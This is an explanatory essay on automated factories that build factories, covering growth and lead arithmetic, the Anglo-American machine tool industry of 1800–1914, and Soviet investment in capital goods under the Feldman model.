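# Automated Factories That Build Automated Factories: Production Feedback Loops and Competitive Advantage

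## How factories that build factories could favour some firms

An automated factory is a plant in which machines do most of the work. Some automated factories make equipment for other factories. If some of that equipment is used to make more equipment, a factory can in principle help build its own successors. Some engineers, economists and executives expect production capacity in such a system to compound like interest, and expect the firm or country that starts first to pull ahead of the rest. Soviet planners argued over a version of this idea in the 1920s, before modern robots existed, and a 1980 NASA study proposed a lunar factory that would copy itself.

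The simplest example would be a plant where robot arms assemble more robot arms from motors, gearboxes and castings. Some of the finished arms would go to an empty building and become the assembly line of a second plant, and the two plants would then equip two more. Robots already build robots at a factory in Guangdong, in southern China, run by KUKA, a German robot maker under Chinese ownership. *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* (March 2025), by the industry analyst SemiAnalysis, reports that a KUKA director expected production to rise from one robot every half hour to one every minute. It is harder to find a case where the finished robots go on to equip more robot plants, because KUKA's business is selling its robots.

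A *capital good* is a product used to make other products, such as a machine tool (a machine that cuts or shapes metal), a robot or a factory building. In a *production loop*, newly made capital goods are used to make more capital goods. A loop can exist without any single machine copying itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, describes a set of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that only the set as a whole reproduces.

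*Closure* is the share of everything a new factory needs that the loop makes for itself. One can measure it by value, mass or number of parts. A plant that casts its own steel frames but buys its chips has higher closure by mass than by value. Estun, a Chinese robot maker, makes up to 95% of its core components in-house, according to SemiAnalysis. But that figure covers only the core components of robots, and a new robot factory also needs walls, power lines, machine tools and steel, so its closure must be lower.

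The *doubling time* is the time capacity or output takes to double, about 0.69 divided by the yearly growth rate. The *construction lag* is the time between committing resources to a factory and getting output from it. Most factories take one to two years to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of growth calculations, puts the average lag at roughly half the building time, since the last machines arrive shortly before the plant opens.

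A *learning curve* is the fall in unit cost, usually a fixed percentage, with each doubling of cumulative output. Solar panels are the standard example, at about 20% per doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes the same rate for humanoid robots. On that assumption, going from 100,000 robots ever made to making a billion a year would involve more than sixteen doublings and cut the unit cost by about 97%.

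A *lights-out factory* is a plant, or part of one, that runs for hours or days with no workers on the floor. SemiAnalysis cites a Xiaomi plant that makes a smartphone every second. Phones are not capital goods, so a lights-out phone factory does not form a production loop.

### The competitive argument

Written out as premises, the case for a lasting advantage runs like this:

1. Automated plants make capital goods faster than plants that depend on human labour, since the machines work day and night and nobody has to recruit a new shift.
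2. Those capital goods go into further plants, which make more capital goods.
3. Costs fall and quality rises as the firm gains experience.
4. Rivals cannot buy equally good machines, or cannot get them as cheaply or as soon.
5. The leader's advantage therefore widens with each round.

SemiAnalysis states the argument most clearly, with China as the leader. It predicts that robots will make more robots in a repeating cycle, with each unit lowering cost and raising quality, until other countries find it extraordinarily hard to compete. The article is advocacy and describes itself as a "Call for Action" for the United States and the West. Its best evidence concerns cost and supply. Building a copy of a common robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China, and even American-made components depend on Chinese parts and materials. The article describes existing robots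 as much more limited than its forecast requires. They need a fixed task and a tightly arranged workplace, and a small deviation can stop them. The predicted cycle cannot start until robots can do varied work.

The article's main historical example is drones. DJI, based in Shenzhen, has over 80% of the world market for commercial drones. GoPro, a Californian maker of action cameras, launched a consumer drone called the Karma in September 2016. According to SemiAnalysis's reconstruction, each new version took GoPro several weeks, because its engineers probably designed in California, sent the details to manufacturers in China, and waited for the product to come back before they could find its faults. DJI could get any part from a Shenzhen factory within hours. Its drone cost $999, compared with $1,099 for the Karma with a camera, flew 50% longer on a battery and already avoided obstacles.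 Two months after the launch, GoPro recalled the Karma because a faulty battery latch made some of them lose power in flight. A corrected version went on sale in 2017 and was GoPro's last drone, according to Videomaker's *GoPro's Leaving the Drone Business for Good* (2018).

Speed of iteration is a plausible part of the explanation. While the Karma was still off the market, The Robot Report, a trade publication, named the lag between design, manufacture, sale and feedback as a major reason non-Chinese firms struggled with camera drones. But the firms themselves add other causes. GoPro blamed thin margins in a crowded market and, as Fortune (2018) reported, a hostile regulatory environment in the United States and Europe. DJI's *Get The Facts* lists an early start, mass production, supply chain integration and research spending. Harvard D3's *DJI* credits both cheap labour and DJI's own factories,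 which let engineers quickly turn a changed specification into a prototype.

GoPro's manufacturers were in Asia too, so the difference in speed between the two companies came from how far their engineers were from the factory. The episode is decent evidence that quick rounds of making and correcting lead to a better and cheaper product. It isn't evidence either way on whether machines that make machines widen a firm's lead, because automation played little part and DJI's drones do not build drones.

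### How fast a loop can grow

Here, r is the value of the new capital goods that a group of factories makes in a year divided by the value of the capital in use, minus the share of that capital that wears out in a year. A firm with $100 million of plant that makes $90 million of new plant a year and loses $10 million to wear has an r of 0.8. If every new machine started work as soon as it was built, the firm's capacity would double in a little over ten months.

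For comparison, Forethought's figures show that American manufacturing in 2022 produced $2.6 of value added a year for every $5.4 of physical capital, a ratio of 0.48 before depreciation. This ratio overstates how quickly factories could reproduce themselves, because much of the value added pays wages and much of it comes from goods that aren't used to make other goods.

New plant does not start work at once. With a construction lag of T years, the plant that opens today came out of the production of T years ago, when there was less capital to produce it. If capital grows steadily at a rate g, the earlier stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−gT), which gives

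g = r · exp(−gT).

(This version subtracts wear before the delay, a simplification.) The growth rate stands on both sides, so one finds it by trial and error.

| Construction lag T | Growth with r = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth with r = 1.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 a year | 0.9 years | 1.60 a year | 0.4 years |
| 0.5 years | 0.59 a year | 1.2 years | 0.98 a year | 0.7 years |
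| 2 years | 0.38 a year | 1.8 years | 0.54 a year | 1.3 years |

When factories take time to build, better machines raise growth less than proportionally. With a two-year lag, doubling r raises growth by only 44%. A firm with ordinary machines and a half-year lag (growth rate 0.59) outgrows a firm whose machines are twice as productive but whose plants take two years to start producing (0.54). So a firm that wants to grow this way should probably focus on speeding up construction, permits and commissioning before it tries to make its robots faster.

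The formula also assumes that the firm keeps everything it makes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a toy example in which automated factories could double in number every two years if they built only new factories, but put only 75% of their effort into doing so. The stock of factories therefore grows by 75% every two years and takes about two and a half years to double. By the same calculation, a robot maker that installed one robot in twenty in its own new plants and sold the rest would need about 28 years to double its capacity.

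### When a lead widens

Suppose two firms begin with one plant each, and one doubles its capacity every two years while the other takes three. After six years they have 8 plants and 4, and after twelve years they have 64 and 16. The ratio between them doubles every six years. A difference in reinvestment can have the same effect as a difference in technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size whose capital could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production after two years.

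An early start gives a firm a relative lead, but that lead widens only if the firm also grows faster than its rivals. Suppose two firms each double their number of plants every two years, and one starts two years before the other. It has 2 plants when its rival opens the first, 16 when the rival has 8, and 128 when the rival has 64. The gap in plants becomes enormous, but the earlier firm always has twice as many. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same point about national economies: if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will always be eight times British output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, warns that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That advantage could decide a war, but it would still be fourfold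 a decade later if both sides kept growing at the same rate.

Learning curves can help a more experienced firm grow faster, because experience makes robots easier to make. Forethought points out that if robots become twice as easy to make, the stock of robots can grow twice as fast. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, compares this with cyclists on a mountain stage. Riders thirty seconds apart keep a steady distance on the flat, but the same thirty-second gap becomes a growing distance once the leader reaches the downhill.

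Suppose the first doubling takes two years, each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, and the leader has the same two-year head start. After about six years the leader has 16 plants and the follower has fewer than 5. Less than eighteen months later, the leader has 64 and the follower has 11. The arithmetic implies that the leader's capacity becomes infinite in year ten, which is a good sign that no firm could sustain this pace; the construction lag alone would set a minimum doubling time. The example also assumes that the follower learns everything from scratch. A follower that can hire the leader's engineers, take the product apart or buy the cheaper robots starts well down the learning curve, so the lead may shrink.

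In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled two blocs competing in AI to test how often an early lead keeps widening. Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so Sytsma drew their values at random from wide ranges and ran the model thousands of times. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs converged. In 2,024 runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, and 96% of those runs included AI that speeds up its own improvement. A loop in which income pays for hardware, and hardware brings in more income, accounted for 80 of the remaining cases. The chosen ranges partly explain the 96% figure, since about five in eight draws included self-improving AI from the start. Even so, reinvestment seldom produced an extreme gap without self-improving AI.

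A single firm would have to grow extremely fast to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before competitors catch up. Its capital would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Forethought thinks this is unlikely but possible.

### Why rivals can often keep up

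Most real automation covers one part of production, and the saving cannot exceed that part's share of the cost. If assembly labour is a tenth of what a robot costs, making it free cuts the cost by at most a tenth, so the same budget buys at most about 11% more robots. That advantage is too small to leave competitors far behind. The KUKA director's thirtyfold speed-up in assembly would make the loop thirty times faster only if parts also arrived thirty times faster. The most expensive component of an industrial robot is its gearbox, at 14% of the cost of goods by SemiAnalysis's figures, and one Japanese company, Nabtesco, supplies nearly 60% of the gearboxes for medium and large robots. A robot maker with fully automated assembly still has to wait for Nabtesco's deliveries, as its competitors do.

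Binder sees less of an obstacle here, at least for an economy as a whole. If people must still do one task in twenty, the workers whom machines replace in the other nineteen can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. This works because people can change jobs, but it offers little help to a firm whose gearbox supplier is at full capacity. The supplier could automate too, but then its other customers would also get cheaper gearboxes.

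Outside finance weakens the argument in a different way. Reinvesting its own profits matters most to a firm that has no other source of money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a $100,000 robot that earns its owner over $200,000 a year after running costs. Such returns would attract a great deal of outside capital, and growth would then depend on how fast anyone could build robots, regardless of whose profits had paid for the first ones. Binder likewise expects a rush of investors bidding up the price of machinery and the wages of construction workers. In the example of two firms with 8 plants and 4, if a bank or a government lends the smaller firm the price of four plants, and somebody will sell it the equipment, it can reach the leader's original 8 in a single construction lag.

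Whether somebody will sell it the equipment is the crux.

 

In robotics, a firm can usually find someone willing to sell it the machines it needs. Robot makers earn their money by selling robots, so one that kept its best machines for itself would give up most of its revenue. A buyer with enough money can also acquire the maker, as the Chinese appliance company Midea did with KUKA in 2016. Forethought doubts that even a government could stop a rival from obtaining a few robots and taking them apart, and expects competing firms to sell the technology abroad unless the state makes a large effort to prevent them.

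Some of the cases SemiAnalysis describes show newer firms catching up with established ones. The Japanese firm Harmonic Drive, founded in 1970, makes strain-wave gears, a very precise type of gearbox. Leaderdrive started in China in 2003 and within fourteen years had 90% of the Chinese market for these gears. Chinese robot makers as a group went from 30% of their home market in 2020 to nearly half, against foreign companies with decades of experience. These gains give at least as much reason to doubt that leads in this industry last as to believe, with SemiAnalysis, that they are the beginning of a lasting Chinese lead.

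Rivals sometimes cannot buy the machines. A government may ban the export, the maker's order book may be full for years, or the machine may be useless without skills that only the maker's staff have. History is a better guide than arithmetic to how common these circumstances are and how long they last, and the same four questions apply to each case. How much of a new factory did the loop make for itself? How long did one round take? What stopped or slowed the loop? Did the firm that ran the loop keep the gains, or did they go to its suppliers, customers or rivals?

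## Machine tools that make machine tools: Britain and the United States, 1800–1914

Machine tools formed the oldest production loop. A lathe turns a piece of metal against a cutter to make it round, a planer slides the metal under a cutter to make it flat, and a milling machine feeds it past a rotating wheel with many cutting teeth. These machines consist largely of shafts, screws, gears and flat surfaces, so a workshop with all three can cut most of the metal parts for another set. A former apprentice at Henry Maudslay's engineering firm in London, quoted in *English and American Tool Builders* (Roe, 1916), recalled that the firm had built nearly all its own lathes, although most of its planers came from Joseph Whitworth, a toolmaker who had once worked there.

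The loop covered little beyond metal cutting. Iron and coal came from outside, builders put up the workshops, and skilled men fitted the machines together by hand. Nobody measured closure at the time, and the nearest figures are for 1958. Carter and Leontief (1969), in *The Position of Metalworking Industries in the Structure of an Industrializing Economy*, estimated that all American metalworking industries together, from toolmakers to car makers, supplied 31% of private capital investment by value that year. Most of the rest was construction. Machinery makes up a larger share of a toolmaker's factory than of the average investment, so closure there was probably higher, but the building still came from outside the loop.

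### How cruder tools made more accurate ones

A machine tends to pass its faults on to whatever it makes. When James Watt was developing his steam engine, the machines for boring cylinders had a cutter that followed the shape of the casting, even when it was crooked. One of his 18-inch cylinders was out of round by three-eighths of an inch. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavy bar through the cylinder, supported it at both ends and made the cutter follow the bar. Two years later Watt's partner reported a 50-inch cylinder whose error was less than the thickness of an old shilling.

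Maudslay had to make an accurate screw without an accurate screw to copy. He built a device that held a hardened knife at a precise slant against a cylinder of wood or soft metal. As the cylinder turned, the slanting edge bit in and drove it steadily lengthwise, while another tool cut a thread along it. He made hundreds of screws this way and put the best into his first screw-cutting lathe, around 1797. This *lead screw* moved the cutter, and gears linked it to the spindle that turned the work, so the cutter advanced the same distance with every turn.

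By about 1800 he had added a set of 28 exchangeable gear wheels, so that one lead screw could cut many different threads. The lead screw had 30 threads to the inch, so one turn moved the cutter a thirtieth of an inch. If the gears turned the work twice in that time, the new screw had 60 threads to the inch. One of the best screws from these lathes was five feet long and ran in a nut that gripped 600 threads at once. Small faults largely cancel out over so many threads, so the nut could move more evenly than it would on any single thread. Instrument makers used this screw to mark the scales of astronomical instruments.

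Flat surfaces posed a similar problem, because a planer needs straight guides and the first guides had to be made without a planer. Toolmakers solved it with three metal plates. Two plates that fit each other perfectly may both be flat, or one may bulge where the other is hollow. A third plate that fits the bulging one must also be hollow, and two hollow plates will not fit each other. Every pair fits only when all three plates are flat. A workman could start with three rough plates, compare them in pairs and remove metal from the high spots until every pair matched.

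Whitworth usually gets the credit for this method, but James Nasmyth, who worked beside Maudslay, recalled such plates in daily use in Maudslay's shop and called the method a very old dodge. Roe thinks Whitworth's contribution was to finish the plates with a hand scraper. Earlier workmen had ground them together with abrasive powder, which wore the metal away wherever it collected. By 1856 Whitworth could exhibit a machine that detected differences in length of a millionth of an inch.

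Engineers developed most of the standard machine tools between about 1800 and 1840. Their improvement depended on people as much as on machines. Joseph Clement worked for Maudslay before setting up his own shop, and Whitworth worked for both men before opening his.

### From muskets to cars

Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) is the standard account of the American industry. At the start of the nineteenth century, manufacturers who needed machine tools often had to build their own. Rosenberg's central idea is *technological convergence*. Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars serve different purposes, but their makers all have to turn, drill, mill and grind metal, and they run into similar problems. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the others. The industries' combined demand could support specialist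 toolmakers, which split off from the workshops of their first users. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, describes the outcome as collective learning, in which competing toolmakers built up a shared pool of knowledge.

The universal milling machine, for example, passed between industries in this way. Early in the Civil War, the Providence Tool Company in Rhode Island was making muskets for the government and needed twist drills, which have spiral grooves, to bore a small part of the firing mechanism. Frederick Howe, the superintendent, saw a workman filing the grooves by hand and decided that this cost too much. He consulted Joseph Brown of Brown and Sharpe, a local firm that made precision instruments and was starting to use the same drills in making sewing machines. Brown designed a milling machine that could cut spirals, gears and many other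 shapes that had required expensive handwork.

The Providence Tool Company bought the first universal milling machine in March 1862. A watch company in Illinois bought another, and one went to France. By the mid-1860s the Philadelphia toolmakers William Sellers and William Bement had each bought some too. Toolmakers need drills and gears to build their own products, so these sales brought the machine into the production loop.

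McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, worked out from Brown and Sharpe's records who bought its machine tools of all kinds:

| Machines shipped to | 1861–64 | 1880–84 | 1895–99 | 1900–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing and shoe machine makers | 22 | 120 | 140 | 253 |
| Bicycle makers | 0 | 0 | 267 | 78 |
| Car makers | 0 | 0 | 55 | 268 |
| Other toolmakers | 16 | 63 | 439 | 649 |

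Gun makers took another 100 machines in the first period, about half of everything the firm shipped. The figures exclude nearly two-fifths of all the machines, which went to agents or to buyers whose trade McDougall could not identify. Even so, the figures fit Rosenberg's account well, because the firm began by equipping gun makers and forty years later was supplying car makers with much the same range of machines.

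Specialist machine tool makers separated from tool users gradually. Brown and Sharpe earned more from sewing machines than from machine tools until 1885. In *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, Thomson (2010) measured the change through patents on metalworking lathes. Firms that sold machine tools received 26% of these patents in 1846–65 and 69% in 1910–21. Many of the others went to manufacturers who used the lathes themselves.

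### How fast the industry grew

Robertson (1966), in *Changing Production of Metalworking Machinery, 1860–1920*, estimated that American output of metalworking machinery, including presses and hammers, was worth about $1 million in 1860, $2.5 million in 1870, $7.5 million in 1880 and $32 million in 1890. On average, it doubled every six years. Growth was slower after 1900, when output adjusted for prices took about thirteen years to double.

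The early figures are rough. The census of 1860 counted 17 toolmakers with 455 workers, but Robertson found that it had left out one of the two largest firms in Philadelphia and had credited the other with products that were not machine tools. He re-estimated Philadelphia's output and assumed that the city made 30% of the national total. His figures for 1880 and 1890 are based largely on data from Cincinnati and New England. None of these figures include the tools that manufacturers built for themselves. The figures from 1900 onwards are much more reliable because the census by then covered the industry properly.

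Counts of firms have similar weaknesses. The trade journal American Machinist listed 46 active toolmakers in 1879 and 132 in 1882, but some of the increase may come from a more thorough second list. The number in Cincinnati rose from 6 in 1880 to 29 in 1900.

The machine tool industry took six years to double. Toolmakers could probably have multiplied their own equipment faster, because most of the machines they built went to other industries. Of the Brown and Sharpe machines whose buyers McDougall could place in an industry, only about 11% went to other toolmakers. The rest went to makers of guns, watches, cash registers and other goods.

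Weak demand held the industry back more than any shortage of machines to make machines. McDougall found that the market for light machine tools stayed small until bicycles, electrical equipment and cash registers became large industries, mostly after 1890. Robertson estimates that the industry's national output fell from $32 million to $11 million in four years during the depression of the 1890s. Toolmakers still had their lathes and planers, but customers bought less.

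### Who kept the gains

Brown and Sharpe is a fair test of the idea that a firm which makes capital goods and reinvests its profits will pull away from its competitors. McDougall's figures from the firm's books show a profit of about a quarter of sales between 1897 and 1904, though this is approximate because the bookkeeping was poor. The owners took less than a fifth of that profit as dividends. Yet Thomson puts the firm's share of American machine tools in 1900 at under 3%, and dividing McDougall's value for its shipments by Robertson's national total gives about 4%. The same division gives 1% for 1890, so the firm may well have been gaining on its competitors, but it was far from dominating them.

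A toolmaker that sold its machines helped its competitors keep up. In 1902 Brown and Sharpe sold 118 machine tools to 41 other American toolmakers, about 8% of its domestic sales. Makers of industrial robots later sold to their customers' competitors in the same way. Some buyers of machine tools copied them. According to Robertson, many Cincinnati firms ordered one lathe or planer from a reputable maker and copied it when they needed more. A Danish firm copied Brown and Sharpe's milling machine and reproduced its catalogue description word for word.

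Workers also spread skills by moving between firms. Thomson traced 106 prominent workers from Brown and Sharpe and found that almost 70% had left for other firms, including about two dozen toolmakers. The company had listed most of these people because of their later success, so ordinary workers probably left less often. Charles Norton, who had developed the firm's grinding machines, left and went on to found a grinding machine company. His machine for grinding crankshafts reportedly did in fifteen minutes what had taken skilled hand workers five hours. Henry Leland, the former head of the sewing machine department, became president of Cadillac.

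Nobody has worked out how such savings were divided between toolmakers, manufacturers and the public, but the toolmakers' share must have been small compared with their machines' effect on the economy. Robertson notes that even in boom years, the output of metalworking machinery was worth a small fraction of 1% of the national product. According to Carlsson's *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective*, industries that use machine tools account for nearly half of manufacturing output in developed countries.

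Some of the gains stayed in particular regions. In the early twentieth century, Ohio, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut had 59% of American machine tool workers but only 22% of machinists. The leading region could still change. Practically all American toolmaking was east of the Alleghenies before 1880, but by the early twentieth century Cincinnati was the country's largest centre. William Lodge, a Cincinnati toolmaker, gave work to other shops that then became toolmakers, and at least nine of his workers left to start firms.

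Leads between countries lasted longer. Roe credits Maudslay's former workmen with keeping English toolmakers ahead of the world for fifty years. British law restricted machinery exports until 1843, but by mid-century France and Germany were importing nearly all their machine tools from England. The United States overtook Britain by developing specialised tools for mass-producing interchangeable parts, rather than by starting earlier or building up more machines. In 1855 Britain bought American machinery for its rifle factory at Enfield. Roe suspects that Whitworth's success contributed to Britain's decline, because his methods dominated British practice for generations.

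The American lead is the best evidence that access to machines may not be enough. Britain was Brown and Sharpe's largest foreign customer, so British manufacturers could buy the same tools as American manufacturers, but they were slow to do so. Mazzoleni (2002), in *The Role of Sales Agents in the Diffusion of U.S. Machine Tool Technology*, describes how Charles Churchill, an American who began importing small tools into Britain in 1865, struggled to sell them. Many prospective customers called them "American rubbish", and he did not equip his first plant with American machine tools until 1889. The most successful agents in Europe often had experience of American production methods, and they sent trained staff to install machines and teach people to use them.

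Ludwig Loewe, a Berlin manufacturer, caught up more quickly because he learned the methods as well as buying the machines. He spent time in American workshops, and from 1870 his firm used American tools to make sewing machines and firearms. The firm soon began building its own machine tools, and American firms complained that it imitated their designs. Loewe's firm later sold American machines across much of Europe.

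Secrecy and patents gave some protection. Samuel Darling, a maker of measuring instruments in Maine, kept his machines and processes hidden from Brown and Sharpe until the firm made him a partner. The French armoury at Saint-Étienne bound its workers to very long terms of service and limited what each could learn about the whole process. American toolmakers were generally more open. An English observer wrote in 1900 that their catalogues gave enough detail for any builder to make the machine, and criticised English firms, which were behind by then, for writing theirs to conceal as much as possible from rivals. Patents could fail in court. Bethlehem Steel sued the toolmaker Niles-Bement-Pond over the steel for a new kind of fast cutting tool, and lost both the case and its patents.

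## Soviet investment in machines to make machines, 1928–1989

American toolmakers sold most of their machines to other industries, so their growth depended on those industries' orders. The Soviet government owned both the machine factories and their customers, so it could decide where the machines went. It deliberately pursued growth by using capital goods to make more capital goods. The share of new machinery and construction that went back into the industries that produced them rose from about 7% in the 1920s to 23% by the mid-1930s, according to Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*.

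### Feldman's model

Grigory Feldman, an electrical engineer at the state planning agency Gosplan, published the theory behind investing in machines to make machines in 1928. The American economist Evsey Domar restated it in 1957, and most economists know it through his version.

Feldman divided the economy into two sectors, one making capital goods and the other consumer goods. A new machine can go to either sector but cannot later be moved to the other. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) lists two further assumptions: each sector needs a fixed amount of capital per unit of yearly output, and there are always enough workers to run new plant.

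The planner then has one choice to make, the share s of new capital goods that the capital-goods sector keeps for itself. If v is the capital-output ratio (the capital needed for one unit of yearly output), the capital-goods sector grows at the rate

g = s / v.

Suppose the sector makes 100 units of equipment in a year and v is 3. If it keeps 30 units for its own use, they raise its yearly output by 10, so it grows by 10% a year. If it keeps 60, it grows by 20%.

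Consumers lose out because the equipment that the first sector keeps cannot go to the second. The table shows an economy that starts with 10 units of capital goods and 90 of consumer goods a year, with a ratio of 3 in both sectors.

| Year | Capital goods, 30% kept | Capital goods, 60% kept | Consumer goods, 30% kept | Consumer goods, 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 16 | 25 | 104 | 100 |
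| 10 | 26 | 62 | 127 | 125 |
| 15 | 42 | 154 | 164 | 186 |
| 20 | 67 | 383 | 224 | 339 |

If the planner chooses the higher share, consumers get less for eleven years than under the lower one. After that they get more each year, and by the fifteenth year they have made up the loss. Consumption in the model still grows in the early years, but more slowly.

Feldman's own advice was fairly cautious. According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, a collection of writings from the debate, he wanted planners to get more out of existing plant until they could build up the capital-goods sector. Another participant, Vladimir Bazarov, warned that growth was bound to slow once the country had restarted the factories left idle by war and revolution.

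It is unclear how closely the government followed Feldman's model. *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) calls it the theoretical basis of Stalin's policies. But *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2022), a survey of recent research, describes plans that often appeared late, contradicted one another and changed during the year. The government clearly raised the share of its output that heavy industry kept, but there is little sign that anyone calculated that share from Feldman's equations.

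### What the first plans built

When the first five-year plan began in 1928, Soviet factories could not yet make most of the equipment for a modern steelworks or car plant, so the government bought designs, machines and advice abroad, especially in the United States. Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect of several Ford factories, designed a tractor plant for Stalingrad, and American firms made and shipped its steel frame and much of its machinery. The plant opened in June 1930 but needed almost two more years to reach its planned output. Ford agreed in 1929 to help build a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod. Arthur McKee, a Cleveland engineering firm, modeled its plan for the Magnitogorsk steelworks in the Urals on the works at Gary, Indiana.

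Closure rose as the new plants began to make equipment the country had previously imported. Between 1928 and 1940, output of pig iron rose by a factor of 4.5, electricity by 9 and machine tools by 20, according to *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012). Machine tool output doubled about every three years, twice as fast as in the United States in the nineteenth century, though it started from a very low level. The total stock of capital outside farming grew more slowly, doubling in about eight years by Allen's figures.

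In the same 2012 figures, output per head rose 80% over the twelve years. This growth began from a low base, because the economy had still not fully recovered from war and revolution in 1928. Zhuravskaya and colleagues find that it returned to its pre-revolutionary trend only in the late 1930s. Measured growth also depends on which year's prices are used. Machines were scarce and expensive in 1928, so an economy that shifted towards making them appears to grow faster at 1928 prices than at later ones.

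### The human cost

To pay for industry and feed the cities, the state forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain. Between 5 million and 10.8 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Ukraine had the most deaths, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. During the famine, the government sold grain to its citizens for gold and used the gold to pay for imports. One study, reported by Zhuravskaya and colleagues, found that collectivisation accounts for up to 52% of the excess deaths in Ukraine, and the weather for no more than 8%.

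Under Stalin, the state also deported about 2.5 million people as kulaks, its name for better-off peasants. It executed about a million people for political reasons between 1922 and 1952, more than three-quarters of them in 1937 and 1938. More than 1.5 million prisoners died in the labour camps.

### Whether the strategy paid

Allen gives the most favourable account of the economics. He simulated the Soviet economy of the 1930s, changing one policy at a time. With 7% of capital goods going back into the capital-goods sector and firms hiring only workers whose output covered their wages, the capital stock outside farming would have been 163 billion roubles in 1939, up from 136 billion in 1928. Raising the share to 23% brings it to 259 billion, an increase of 59% by Allen's own figures, although he writes 90%. Letting firms borrow freely to meet output targets, so that they hired people who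 would otherwise have had no work, brings it to 318 billion. Collectivisation adds only another 8%.

If Allen is right, reinvestment produced most of the growth, and collectivization, the policy that killed the most people, added very little. He also finds that consumption per head rose by a quarter during the 1930s, as Feldman had hoped. Zhuravskaya and colleagues cast doubt on that finding, citing household surveys that suggest people ate fewer calories and wage data that suggest industrial workers were barely better off in the mid-1930s than before the revolution. Allen's simulation matches the actual capital stock of 1939 almost exactly, but that match is weaker evidence about what would have happened under other policies.

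Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Industrialization and Economic Development*. They compared Soviet data with a standard growth model to identify the barriers that kept workers and capital out of industry. Before the First World War, the biggest were monopoly power and obstacles to starting new firms. Soviet industrialisation worked mainly by reducing these barriers, while productivity in farming and industry fell well below its earlier path. They found no evidence that a "Big Push", in which industries expand together and make one another more productive, drove growth.

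Their 2013 version estimates how this affected consumers. Compared with a continuation of the tsarist economy, the loss in 1928–40 was equivalent to 24% of consumption, while people born in 1940 gained about 16% over their lives. The early loss overstates the harm done by Stalin's economic policies, because 14 percentage points of it came from the low capital stock of 1928, but none of these figures include the harm done by repression. Someone born in 1928 would have been about 31% better off if the Soviet economy had followed Japan's path.

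Both accounts attribute most of the growth to moving workers and capital out of farming, where 87% of the workforce produced only 48% of output in 1928. Zhuravskaya and colleagues calculate that moving a tenth of the workforce into industry would have raised output by about a third if productivity in each sector had stayed the same. The loop therefore had a large reserve of workers to draw on, and much of the growth came from using it up.

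Many of the gains went to the military, and by 1939 the Soviet Union was one of the world's two largest weapons producers. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the 2013 paper, finds no special growth bonus from Magnitogorsk and similar projects but calls the Magnitogorsk complex a priceless asset in the Second World War.

### Why growth slowed

Soviet planners kept investing at a high rate for decades, but they got less and less for it. Allen gives these average yearly growth rates, in per cent:

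| Period | Output | Capital | Labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Productivity here means output per combined unit of capital, labour and land. In the late 1970s capital grew by 6.8% a year and output by 2.6%, so the capital-output ratio was rising by about 4% a year. Feldman had treated this ratio as fixed. In his formula, a rise in the ratio from 3 to 6 halves the growth rate.

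One explanation is that the country ran out of spare workers. How much this explains depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour, which measures how easily machines can replace people. As capital per worker rises, the return on an extra machine falls relative to the return on an extra worker. The elasticity is the percentage rise in capital per worker divided by the percentage fall in this relative return. A 1% rise in capital per worker therefore lowers the relative return by 1% if the elasticity is 1, and by 2.5% if it is 0.4. At an elasticity of zero, machines cannot replace workers at all, so an extra lathe without an operator adds no output.

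In 1970 the American economist Martin Weitzman estimated the Soviet elasticity at 0.403. The table shows what his equation implies if the number of workers stays the same and technology does not improve. In both columns, the first 1% of extra capital adds about 0.64% to output.

| Capital | Output, elasticity 0.4 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.42 |
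| 8 | 1.89 | 3.78 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, each doubling of capital adds 56% to output. If it is 0.4, the third doubling adds only 9%, and no amount of capital alone can double output. Allen put Weitzman's numbers and actual Soviet investment rates into a simple growth model. The model reproduced the fast growth and the later slowdown, ending within 10% of actual output per head in 1989.

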